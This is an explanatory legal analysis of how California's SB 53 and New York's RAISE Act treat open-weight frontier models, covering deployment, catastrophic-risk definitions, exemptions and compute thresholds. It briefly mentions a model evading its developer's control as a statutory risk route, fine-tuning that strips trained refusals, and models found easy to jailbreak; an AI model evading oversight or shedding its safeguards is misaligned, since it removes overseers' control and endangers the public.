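# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to open-weight frontier models

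## What are the two laws, and what does it mean to release a model's weights?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws about the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report alongside each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

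These duties are harder to picture for a developer that puts its model online for anyone to download than for a company that keeps its model on its own computers and sells access to it. Once people can download the model, the developer no longer decides who runs it or what they change in it.

### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A modern AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers. Training starts with numbers that produce gibberish and adjusts them in small steps, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs become useful. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

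Anyone with the weights, fairly ordinary software and enough hardware can run the model. The hardware is the expensive part. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an external drive.

When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, the model runs on the company's servers, and customers send requests and receive only the answers. The company can therefore log and filter requests and suspend accounts. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can switch every customer to a corrected model at once.

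In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights for download, under any licence, including one that restricts use. The downloader runs a copy on a machine the developer has no connection to, so the developer cannot monitor how it is used. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can delete the file from its own page, but existing copies keep working and their holders can pass them on. A holder can also train the model further ("fine-tuning"), and a little of this can undo the refusals that the developer trained in. A licence may forbid all of that, but to enforce it the developer has to find the holder and bring a legal claim.

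The two arrangements are often combined for one model. A developer may publish the weights and also run the model as a paid service, but it keeps the usual controls only over its own service. Cloud companies may also host the downloaded weights, in which case they, rather than the developer, see the traffic.

### How the two laws came about

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether systems were used in high-risk environments. The veto led to an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its June report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any particular bill and offered principles under the motto "trust but verify".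 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, took up these principles within weeks. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the parts of SB 1047 that the new bill left out, including annual independent audits, duties that applied before training began, and a requirement that developers be able to shut a covered model down completely. The last omission matters for open weights because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machine. Critics had attacked the shutdown requirement as technically infeasible and as a barrier to open-source development.

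The law that remained is about disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get some ways to check what the companies tell them.

New York took longer to arrive at a similar law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the dates. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that lawmakers would pass the following year. The amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. That bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 text, including its ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical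 harm, and replaces it with a new article. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the start date at 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the New York law now concentrates on transparency and reporting, as California's does, and no longer restricts deployment directly.

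Both states are still developing their AI rules. In September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. On 18 September he also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). In New York, a proposed second bill would introduce independent audits and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026).

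### Who owes which duties

Both laws sort developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is a person (including a company) who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later training by the developer. A foundation model is one that was trained on a broad data set, is designed for general output and can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

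A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The category depends on revenue, not on how capable the model is. A small frontier developer inside a high-revenue corporate group therefore qualifies, while an independent one with an equally capable model and little revenue doesn't qualify until the January after its annual revenue passes $500 million.

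| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
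| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers, within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify | Large frontier developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the regulator agrees to |
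| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Make no such statement about compliance with one's own framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | Large frontier developers, with renewal at least every two years |

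"Internal use" in the table means the developer runs the model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model. The bans on false statements do not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers in the lower tier have few obligations. Their transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The report does not have to cover risks, so under these two laws an independent laboratory below the revenue line could publish a frontier model's weights without a risk assessment. It would still have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but both laws impose civil penalties only on large frontier developers.

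The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and of the two tiers. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the Legislature would have to make any change.

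### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework, the risk summaries and one of the bans on false statements all depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and its definition is narrower than the everyday phrase. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. What the developer does must threaten to contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must be doing at least one of the following:

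1. giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. engaging, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in conduct that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had committed it;
3. evading the control of its frontier developer or user.

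The definition requires both the scale of harm and one of the routes to it. Expert help with a chemical weapon that could injure at most ten people falls outside it because the harm is too small. As worded, the definition also excludes a billion-dollar computer intrusion that a person directs throughout, using the model as a tool, because the second route requires the absence of meaningful human supervision.

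Summaries of the law tend to misstate its definition of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty threshold and the three routes as four alternatives, which would make weapons assistance a catastrophic risk at any scale. Wiley adds a qualifier about "materially increased catastrophic risk" to the third route, but the statute uses that qualifier in its definition of a critical safety incident.

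Both laws also exclude risks from three sources: information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful federal government activity, and a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The definition's opening words matter for open weights because they do not require the developer to be the one running the model when the harm happens. Deploying the model can be enough to count as the developer's contribution, and both laws define "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification and copying.

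### Where New York departs from California

One analysis can mostly serve for both states, because New York copied. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) include all twelve of California's, in the same words apart from cross-references and the way figures appear on the page. The four that New York added identify the regulator and spell out who counts as a "person". The operative sections are close too, but not identical, and these are the main differences:

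- New York wants incident reports within 72 hours where California allows 15 days, though both demand notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
- New York forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the regulator opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
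- A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each listed topic, while a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" it.
- New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, may write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, and Cooley finds no similar grant of power in SB 53.
- California protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations and makes large frontier developers run an anonymous internal channel for them, whereas the 2026 New York text has no such section.
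- New York sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations.
- New York's law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit.
- New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, along with a public-private research consortium called Empire AI, and California has no academic exemption.
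- New York expressly leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm, an argument with obvious appeal for a developer whose downloaded model somebody else has altered, and SB 53 has no matching clause.

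## Does either law exempt openly released weights?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act exempts open-weight releases, and both laws' definitions of deployment cover them. Some developers of open models fall outside the laws because they have never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the same threshold applies to developers of closed models.

### What counts as deploying a model

The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model, so whether a public download triggers it depends on what counts as deployment. SB 53 and the current New York text, which the New York State Senate publishes, share one definition. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software.

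A developer makes weights available by putting them on a public page, arguably even before anyone downloads them. No sale, contract or delivery is needed. Neither law defines "third party", but members of the public clearly qualify, though a sister company might be harder to classify.

The word "or" joins the four purposes, so one is enough to meet the definition. A hosted service meets it because customers use the model, and perhaps because they combine it with their own software, but they can't copy it. Someone who downloads the weights can do all four. The definition therefore fits an open-weight release more completely than a hosted service, and "copying" would be odd to include if lawmakers had only hosted services in mind.

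A model's price and licence don't affect whether its developer must publish a transparency report. Even if the licence forbids modification or commercial use, the developer has still made the model available for use and copying. The licence terms belong in the report as restrictions on use.

A developer would have only a weak argument that weights aren't a model. Both laws define an AI model as a "system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a file of numbers does nothing until somebody loads it into software. But both laws also define weights as parameters in a frontier model, and both require large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase that makes sense only if developers release other weights. The California Legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to give effect to its purposes.

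The definition of "deploy" has one exclusion, which covers giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A laboratory can therefore give a model to outside testers before launch without publishing a report. A developer might try to use the same exclusion for a public download by calling it a research preview and inviting everyone to evaluate it. The laws don't specify whose purpose counts, or how to determine the primary purpose among thousands of downloaders. But once anyone may use the weights for any purpose, it is hard to argue that testing is the primary one, and people who build products on the weights are not evaluating them. A release to a closed group of vetted researchers would have a stronger claim to the exclusion, though no court has ruled on either case.

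### The exemptions that do exist

In the New York State Assembly's bill, the exemption for academic research applies to the institution doing the research. It does not cover a company that publishes weights for academics to study or, on the plain wording, a university in Massachusetts. The 2025 RAISE text did not limit the exemption by location. The only other exemption is for Empire AI and its associated institute.

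New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so a loose collective of volunteers who trained a frontier model together would count as a developer.

SB 53 has no exemption for openly released weights. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it, but neither limit depends on whether the weights are open. The statute mentions the open-source community once, in section 22757.14, which requires the Department of Technology to consider input from that community and other groups when it makes yearly recommendations on the definitions. Those recommendations don't cover the word "deploy", so advocates of open weights who want an exemption for downloads would have to ask the Legislature directly.

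New York's RAISE Act does not mention open source, but from 2028 its new office must report every year and may recommend changes to any part of the law.

### Two exclusions an open-weight developer might invoke

The exclusion from catastrophic risk for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or journal article. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives expert help with a chemical weapon. It can't use the exclusion by arguing that its release adds no danger because a rival's downloadable model already gives the same help. This is true however small the rival's model is, because the definition of a foundation model has no computing threshold.

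The reasoning behind this baseline comes from California's expert working group, which advised lawmakers to ask whether models add to the risks that society already accepts from earlier technology, such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed this comparison in its September analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesize that information and guide the user in making a new pathogen. The baseline is therefore the world before frontier models. If it included rival models, developers could use the first open release with a dangerous ability to justify every later one.

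It is unclear whether a model's answer posted on a website counts as coming from the website, as a literal reading suggests, or from the model, as the purpose of the exclusion suggests. A developer might also argue that its conduct does not "materially contribute" to the harm, as the opening words of the definition require, when another model is already easily available. This seems the weaker view, because lawmakers expressly addressed alternative sources and left models out, and that choice would mean little if developers could bring them back in through the word "materially". In any case, the exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so it does not help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack unsupervised.

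The other exclusion concerns harm from a model "in combination with other software". Attackers usually connect the model to tools that scan networks or run code, without the developer's involvement. However, the exclusion applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, regardless of who assembled the system. It applies if the attackers' own scanner found the security hole and the model merely translated the ransom note, but not if the model found the hole. The exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

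The exclusion also does not mention modification. The definition of "deploy" lists modification and combination with other software separately, which suggests that a fine-tuned copy is not a "combination" and that fine-tuning does not trigger the exclusion.

Lawmakers added both exclusions in response to industry requests. In July 2025, a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked them to leave out "publicly available data" and "nonmaterial contribution", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Lawmakers agreed to both but limited the first so that it does not cover other models.

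### What New York repealed

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 did not exempt open weights either, and it would have restricted them much more. Its central rule, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's use, storage or release of the model. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through serious criminal conduct by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention.

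A company that hosts its model could have argued that it kept the risk reasonable by filtering requests and suspending accounts, but an open-weight developer could not. The text also required developers to test whether misuse, modification or combination with other software would increase the risk, so an open-weight developer would have had to judge how the model behaves after someone has trained away its refusals. It could therefore have been lawful to host one model but unlawful to publish the weights of another that was equally capable.

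MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself judged too risky, but the text had no such limit. The attorney general could have disputed the developer's judgement in court and sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An injunction would have been less effective against an open release than against a hosted one, because it could only have stopped further distribution of the weights.

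Since the RAISE Act was rewritten, New York cannot block a release on the ground that the model is too dangerous. A large developer can release a model despite alarming test results unless its own framework forbids the release.

The 2025 text also defined reportable incidents more broadly than today's, most of whose incident categories require actual harm. It covered malicious use, theft and "inadvertent release" of the weights, unauthorized use of the model, and the critical failure of controls, including those that limit people's ability to modify the model. Each counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Deliberately publishing the weights would not itself have been an incident, because the release would not have been inadvertent. But suppose a developer trained its model to resist harmful fine-tuning, and a week after the release a hobbyist posted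 a method that defeated the protection. If this showed an increased risk, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it, even though nobody had yet been harmed.

The third change concerns distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The 2025 text treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Developers of open models often publish smaller versions of this sort because people can run them on modest hardware, and the deployment ban would have applied to each. The provision would have covered few outside developers, because it applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. The rewritten law has no separate rule for distilled models, so they count as frontier models only if they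 meet the general definition.

One provision favoured developers. Where another person inflicted the harm, the 2025 text attributed it to the developer only if all of the following held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

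Most misuse of downloaded weights involves such a person, so open-weight developers would have relied heavily on this test. However, the last condition could have been used against them. The attorney general might have argued that keeping the weights private was the security measure that would have prevented the harm, so the developer was at fault for publishing them. A developer would have replied that the wording covers how developers build and protect a model, not whether they may release it. The repeal left this question unresolved. It removed the defence, but also the ban that developers would mainly have needed it for. The clause that lets developers blame someone else remains from the 2025 text.

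Open-weight developers benefited from the rewrite, though they don't seem to have been the reason for it. According to MultiState, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the resulting law as harmonizing directly with existing rules.

### The argument over open weights

Opponents of the New York bill made the clearest case for exempting open models. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill would likely be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in the state. Meta and IBM launched the group, according to a notice on its website. The group argued that a developer cannot foresee and prevent malicious uses when other people control how the model runs. It said developers would therefore stop releasing models or forbid New York companies to use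 them, and startups would have to pay for what they now get free. City & State New York (2025) reported that AIN, a lobby for startups, also warned that New York's AI bills would restrict open-source development and strengthen "big tech".

Other trade groups argued about who should be blamed, mostly using car analogies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) compared the developer to an engine maker whose engine explodes after a mechanic has modified it. NetChoice (2025) pointed out that nobody holds a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds. A joint letter, Chamber of Progress' *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), asked for rules against specific misuse instead of rules for foundation models. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, also used a car analogy, asking in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*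 (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags.

These comparisons conflict less than they seem to. A car manufacturer fits seatbelts before the sale, no matter who later causes a crash. Similarly, a developer can do little about misuse of open weights after release, which is a good reason to require testing and a plan before release and to avoid imposing duties that assume the developer still has control afterwards.

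The opponents overstated parts of the bill. CCIA told lawmakers that developers would be liable for what third parties did, but the version that passed gave private parties no right to sue, and its test for intervening human actors narrowed what the state could attribute to a developer. CCIA also objected that the bill would void contract terms that shift liability to users. This was a serious point for open-source licences, which usually contain such terms, but the version that passed has no provision voiding them. Opponents also warned of a "de facto ban", but the bill prohibited only releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Still, a developer unsure whether its model created such a risk might well have held it back, since it could not have undone a mistaken release.

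In California the dispute was narrower, since SB 53 did not ban deployment. The Chamber of Commerce coalition complained in July that incident reporting was "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system", and asked lawmakers to clarify that a model's original developer does not count as the developer of versions modified by others. In September the Chamber, CCIA and the trade group TechNet repeated the request, asking for the bill to state that a developer's obligations "do not extend to models that have been substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They also said the bill should reflect realities such as open-source models.

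The same groups wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with powerful models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so this change would have brought more open-weight developers under the law.

The committee's September lists of supporters and opponents do not include Meta. The company's public case for openness dates from the fight over SB 1047, and part of that case was commercial. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as writing that the company had saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and network designs.

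Supporters of SB 53 replied that the duties were light and that the largest companies had already accepted them. Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, said it would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and make competition fairer. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, warned that without a law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. That argument counts against exempting open weights, because exempt developers could still make those cuts.

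*SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer sympathetic to the bill, gives the fullest reply on open weights, though it discusses the summer 2025 draft. It states that the rules apply whether or not a developer open-sources its models. It argues that the burden is reasonable because small developers fall below the thresholds and nobody is penalized for failing to report misuse they could not have known about. Both points hold for the final law, where the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

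Another reason in the explainer no longer holds. The draft required developers to describe how they would monitor and respond to incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". In July the committee added a requirement to disclose whether the developer could shut its models down, and explained that this would not apply to open-weight models because no developer can fully shut them down. The final law omits both the shutdown disclosure and the qualifying phrase. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".

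The trade groups' clause on modified models is missing too. A regulator could treat these omissions as evidence that lawmakers considered special treatment for open weights and decided against it. An open-weight developer could answer that the committee described the September changes as simplifying the disclosures, and that a qualification about control became unnecessary once the law required only a description of the developer's approach. This explanation is plausible for the phrase about control but less convincing for the clause on modified models, which the trade groups requested twice and lawmakers never adopted.

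## Which open-weight models and developers do the laws cover?

Both laws cover an open-weight model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Where developers of open-weight models have published enough information to calculate the total, it is well below that threshold. For a model above the threshold, coverage also depends on who did the computing and, in New York, on a connection to the state.

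### Counting to 10^26

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Both laws count "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of how precise the numbers are. A developer can get more operations per second out of the same chip by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

The compute total starts with the original training run, which is mostly pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The developer must add the compute used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that it applies to a preceding foundation model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because all these stages count, a developer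 can't stay below the threshold by splitting up its training programme.

Neither law prescribes a way to do the count. Engineers usually estimate pretraining with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. "Active" parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Many large models are divided into many sub-networks and send each token through only a few, so a given token does not use most of the weights. For each token, producing the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per active weight, for a total of about six.

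Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Each training token therefore takes about 6 × 42 billion = 252 billion operations. At that rate, reaching the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations would take roughly 397 trillion tokens. For comparison, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. Pretraining alone is very unlikely to have exceeded the threshold.

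The rule of thumb leaves out reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6. If Meta pretrained the model on 40 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold, Meta would then have had to generate and train on roughly 270 trillion tokens of attempts, using nine times as much computing as in pretraining. That would be a lot, but an outsider can't rule it out from the parameter count.

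A larger parent model could also change the answer. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the open-weight version of its Muse Spark model, with additional safety training. If Meta started from weights it had already trained, the earlier training counts. If it made the model by cutting parts out of a bigger one, the bigger model's training arguably counts too, because doing so is a material modification of a preceding model. In that case, the figure of 42 billion would badly understate the total. Meta's announcement gives neither the training compute nor the number of tokens, so readers can't calculate the total from it.

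Some computing is hard to classify even with full access to a developer's records. Abandoned runs and small experiments probably don't count, since the finished weights contain nothing from them. Computing used to generate synthetic training text is less clear. Generating the text isn't training, but a model that learned from the text was arguably "trained using" that computing. A developer close to the threshold would have to choose a counting rule and be ready to defend it.

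### What the published figures show

For some well-known open-weight models, the developers have published both numbers in the formula. The last two columns of this table show the rule of thumb's results for those models.

| Model and release date | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
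| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |

Llama 3.1 405B comes closest to the laws' computing threshold because it uses all its weights for every token. The three Chinese models are newer and took about a tenth as much computing to train. Their developers could have used twenty times as much computing as they did and still had no obligations under either law.

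In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that, according to outside analysts, only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. DeepSeek's latest models at the time did not exceed it. xAI has published the weights of older Grok models. If it does the same for a Grok model trained with more than 10^26 operations, both laws will cover that release.

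None of these estimates puts a downloadable model above the threshold, but most are for models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may have used much more compute. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters would cross the threshold at about 167 trillion pretraining tokens. A developer would therefore need far more data than Alibaba reported, a much larger model, or very heavy reinforcement learning to cross it.

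### Capable models below the line

The threshold is a proxy for capability, and it became less accurate in 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

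The figure is comparable to the statutory threshold only if it includes later training. backslashN (2026) reports in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that it does, citing a clarification on social media. backslashN also quotes Anthropic's article as adding that many of the models used "considerably less".

The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fall below the threshold and that the stronger Fable and Mythos models may be above it. He had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, about four times his revised guess. A careful outsider's estimate therefore now appears to have put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A regulator relying on outside estimates would face the same problem.

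Anthropic keeps its weights private, but its figures also matter for open-weight models. If a company can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, a developer some months behind can release a very capable open-weight model without coming near the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that more efficient training could have this effect. It also noted that DeepSeek's models fell outside the law, even though a US government testing centre found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (get to comply with requests they would normally refuse) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

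### When a large company's open model is below the line

A large frontier developer's framework and incident reports have to cover only its frontier models, and a transparency report is due only when it deploys one. Suppose a company sells access to a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights of another trained with 5 × 10^25. The company must have a framework and a transparency report for the closed model but not for the open one, even though the open model is the one it can't withdraw if something goes wrong.

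According to the California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, lawmakers excluded foundation models below the compute threshold as one of the changes they made to narrow the bill and address opposition.

A few provisions are still relevant to the smaller model. SB 53's whistleblower section has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models instead of the frontier models in the main definition. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer is therefore protected from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger from an open model that is too small to count as a frontier model. California also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving such models, but doesn't require it.

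The ban on false statements about a company's compliance with its own framework may also apply, because it is not expressly limited to statements about frontier models. Meta, for example, announced that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open in line with its framework. If Meta is a large frontier developer, the attorney general could argue that this statement must be accurate regardless of how much computing power the model took. Meta could reply that the law defines a "frontier AI framework" as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, that catastrophic risk requires a frontier model, and that its promises about smaller models therefore fall outside the statutory framework. The attorney general's argument seems stronger when a company applies one framework to all its models, because people reading the announcement would take it as a statement about that framework.

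A model can also cross the compute threshold after its first release. If the developer of the open model in the example trains it for another 6 × 10^25 operations, the new version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. Copies of the old version remain below the threshold.

### People who alter released weights

Users often fine-tune open-weight models, usually with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^21 to adapt it to answer customers' questions. Producing the adapted copy took more than 10^26 operations in total. No court or regulator has decided whether the company is now a frontier developer, which depends on how two provisions are read together.

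One provision defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing on that model to meet the threshold. The other, the counting rule, adds the computing used for later modifications of a "preceding foundation model" to the computing used for the original training run.

On a cumulative reading, the computing used to train the original model counts toward the fine-tuner's total. The counting rule does not require the same person to have made the preceding model, so the fine-tuner has trained a frontier model whose computing meets the threshold. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to support this reading. California's instruction to construe the law liberally also gives it some support.

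On the other reading, only the person's own computing counts. The company used 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer. The counting rule then serves only to stop a developer from leaving out its own later training.

The own-computing reading fits the text better. If inherited computing counted, anyone who finished training a frontier model would meet the condition about what "the person has used", so those words would add nothing. A supporter of the cumulative reading could answer that the condition covers unfinished runs, where the developer still only intends to reach the total, but that explains only the words "intends to use", not "has used".

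Lawmakers' stated aims also support the non-cumulative reading. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it told the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on developers "who are themselves at the frontier". Under the cumulative reading, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model would become a frontier developer and might have to publish a transparency report when posting the result.

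The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned versions of covered models. From 2027, a version would have qualified if the fine-tuning exceeded a computing threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million, as the excerpt in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows. SB 53 has no such rule. It would be odd for SB 53, the narrower law, to include people who fine-tune cheaply without mentioning it when even SB 1047 excluded them, though one could infer that lawmakers left the matter to the general counting rule.

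Law firms' advice is consistent with this, though it does not address the wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells companies to check whether their own training exceeds the threshold, and treats companies that only build applications on other developers' models as outside the definition.

The own-computing reading leaves a gap. If one laboratory publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer under this reading. The model might be more capable than some that the laws cover, yet nobody would have to report on it. Curl worries about this outcome and names Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI as application companies that could offer capabilities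 at or near the frontier by fine-tuning open weights.

Curl's example of the opposite danger is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, the cumulative reading might make it a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it in the upper tier. Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen. But the published numbers for Qwen3 suggest about 5% of the threshold, so Airbnb would not be a frontier developer under either reading unless it switched to a model that took far more computing to train.

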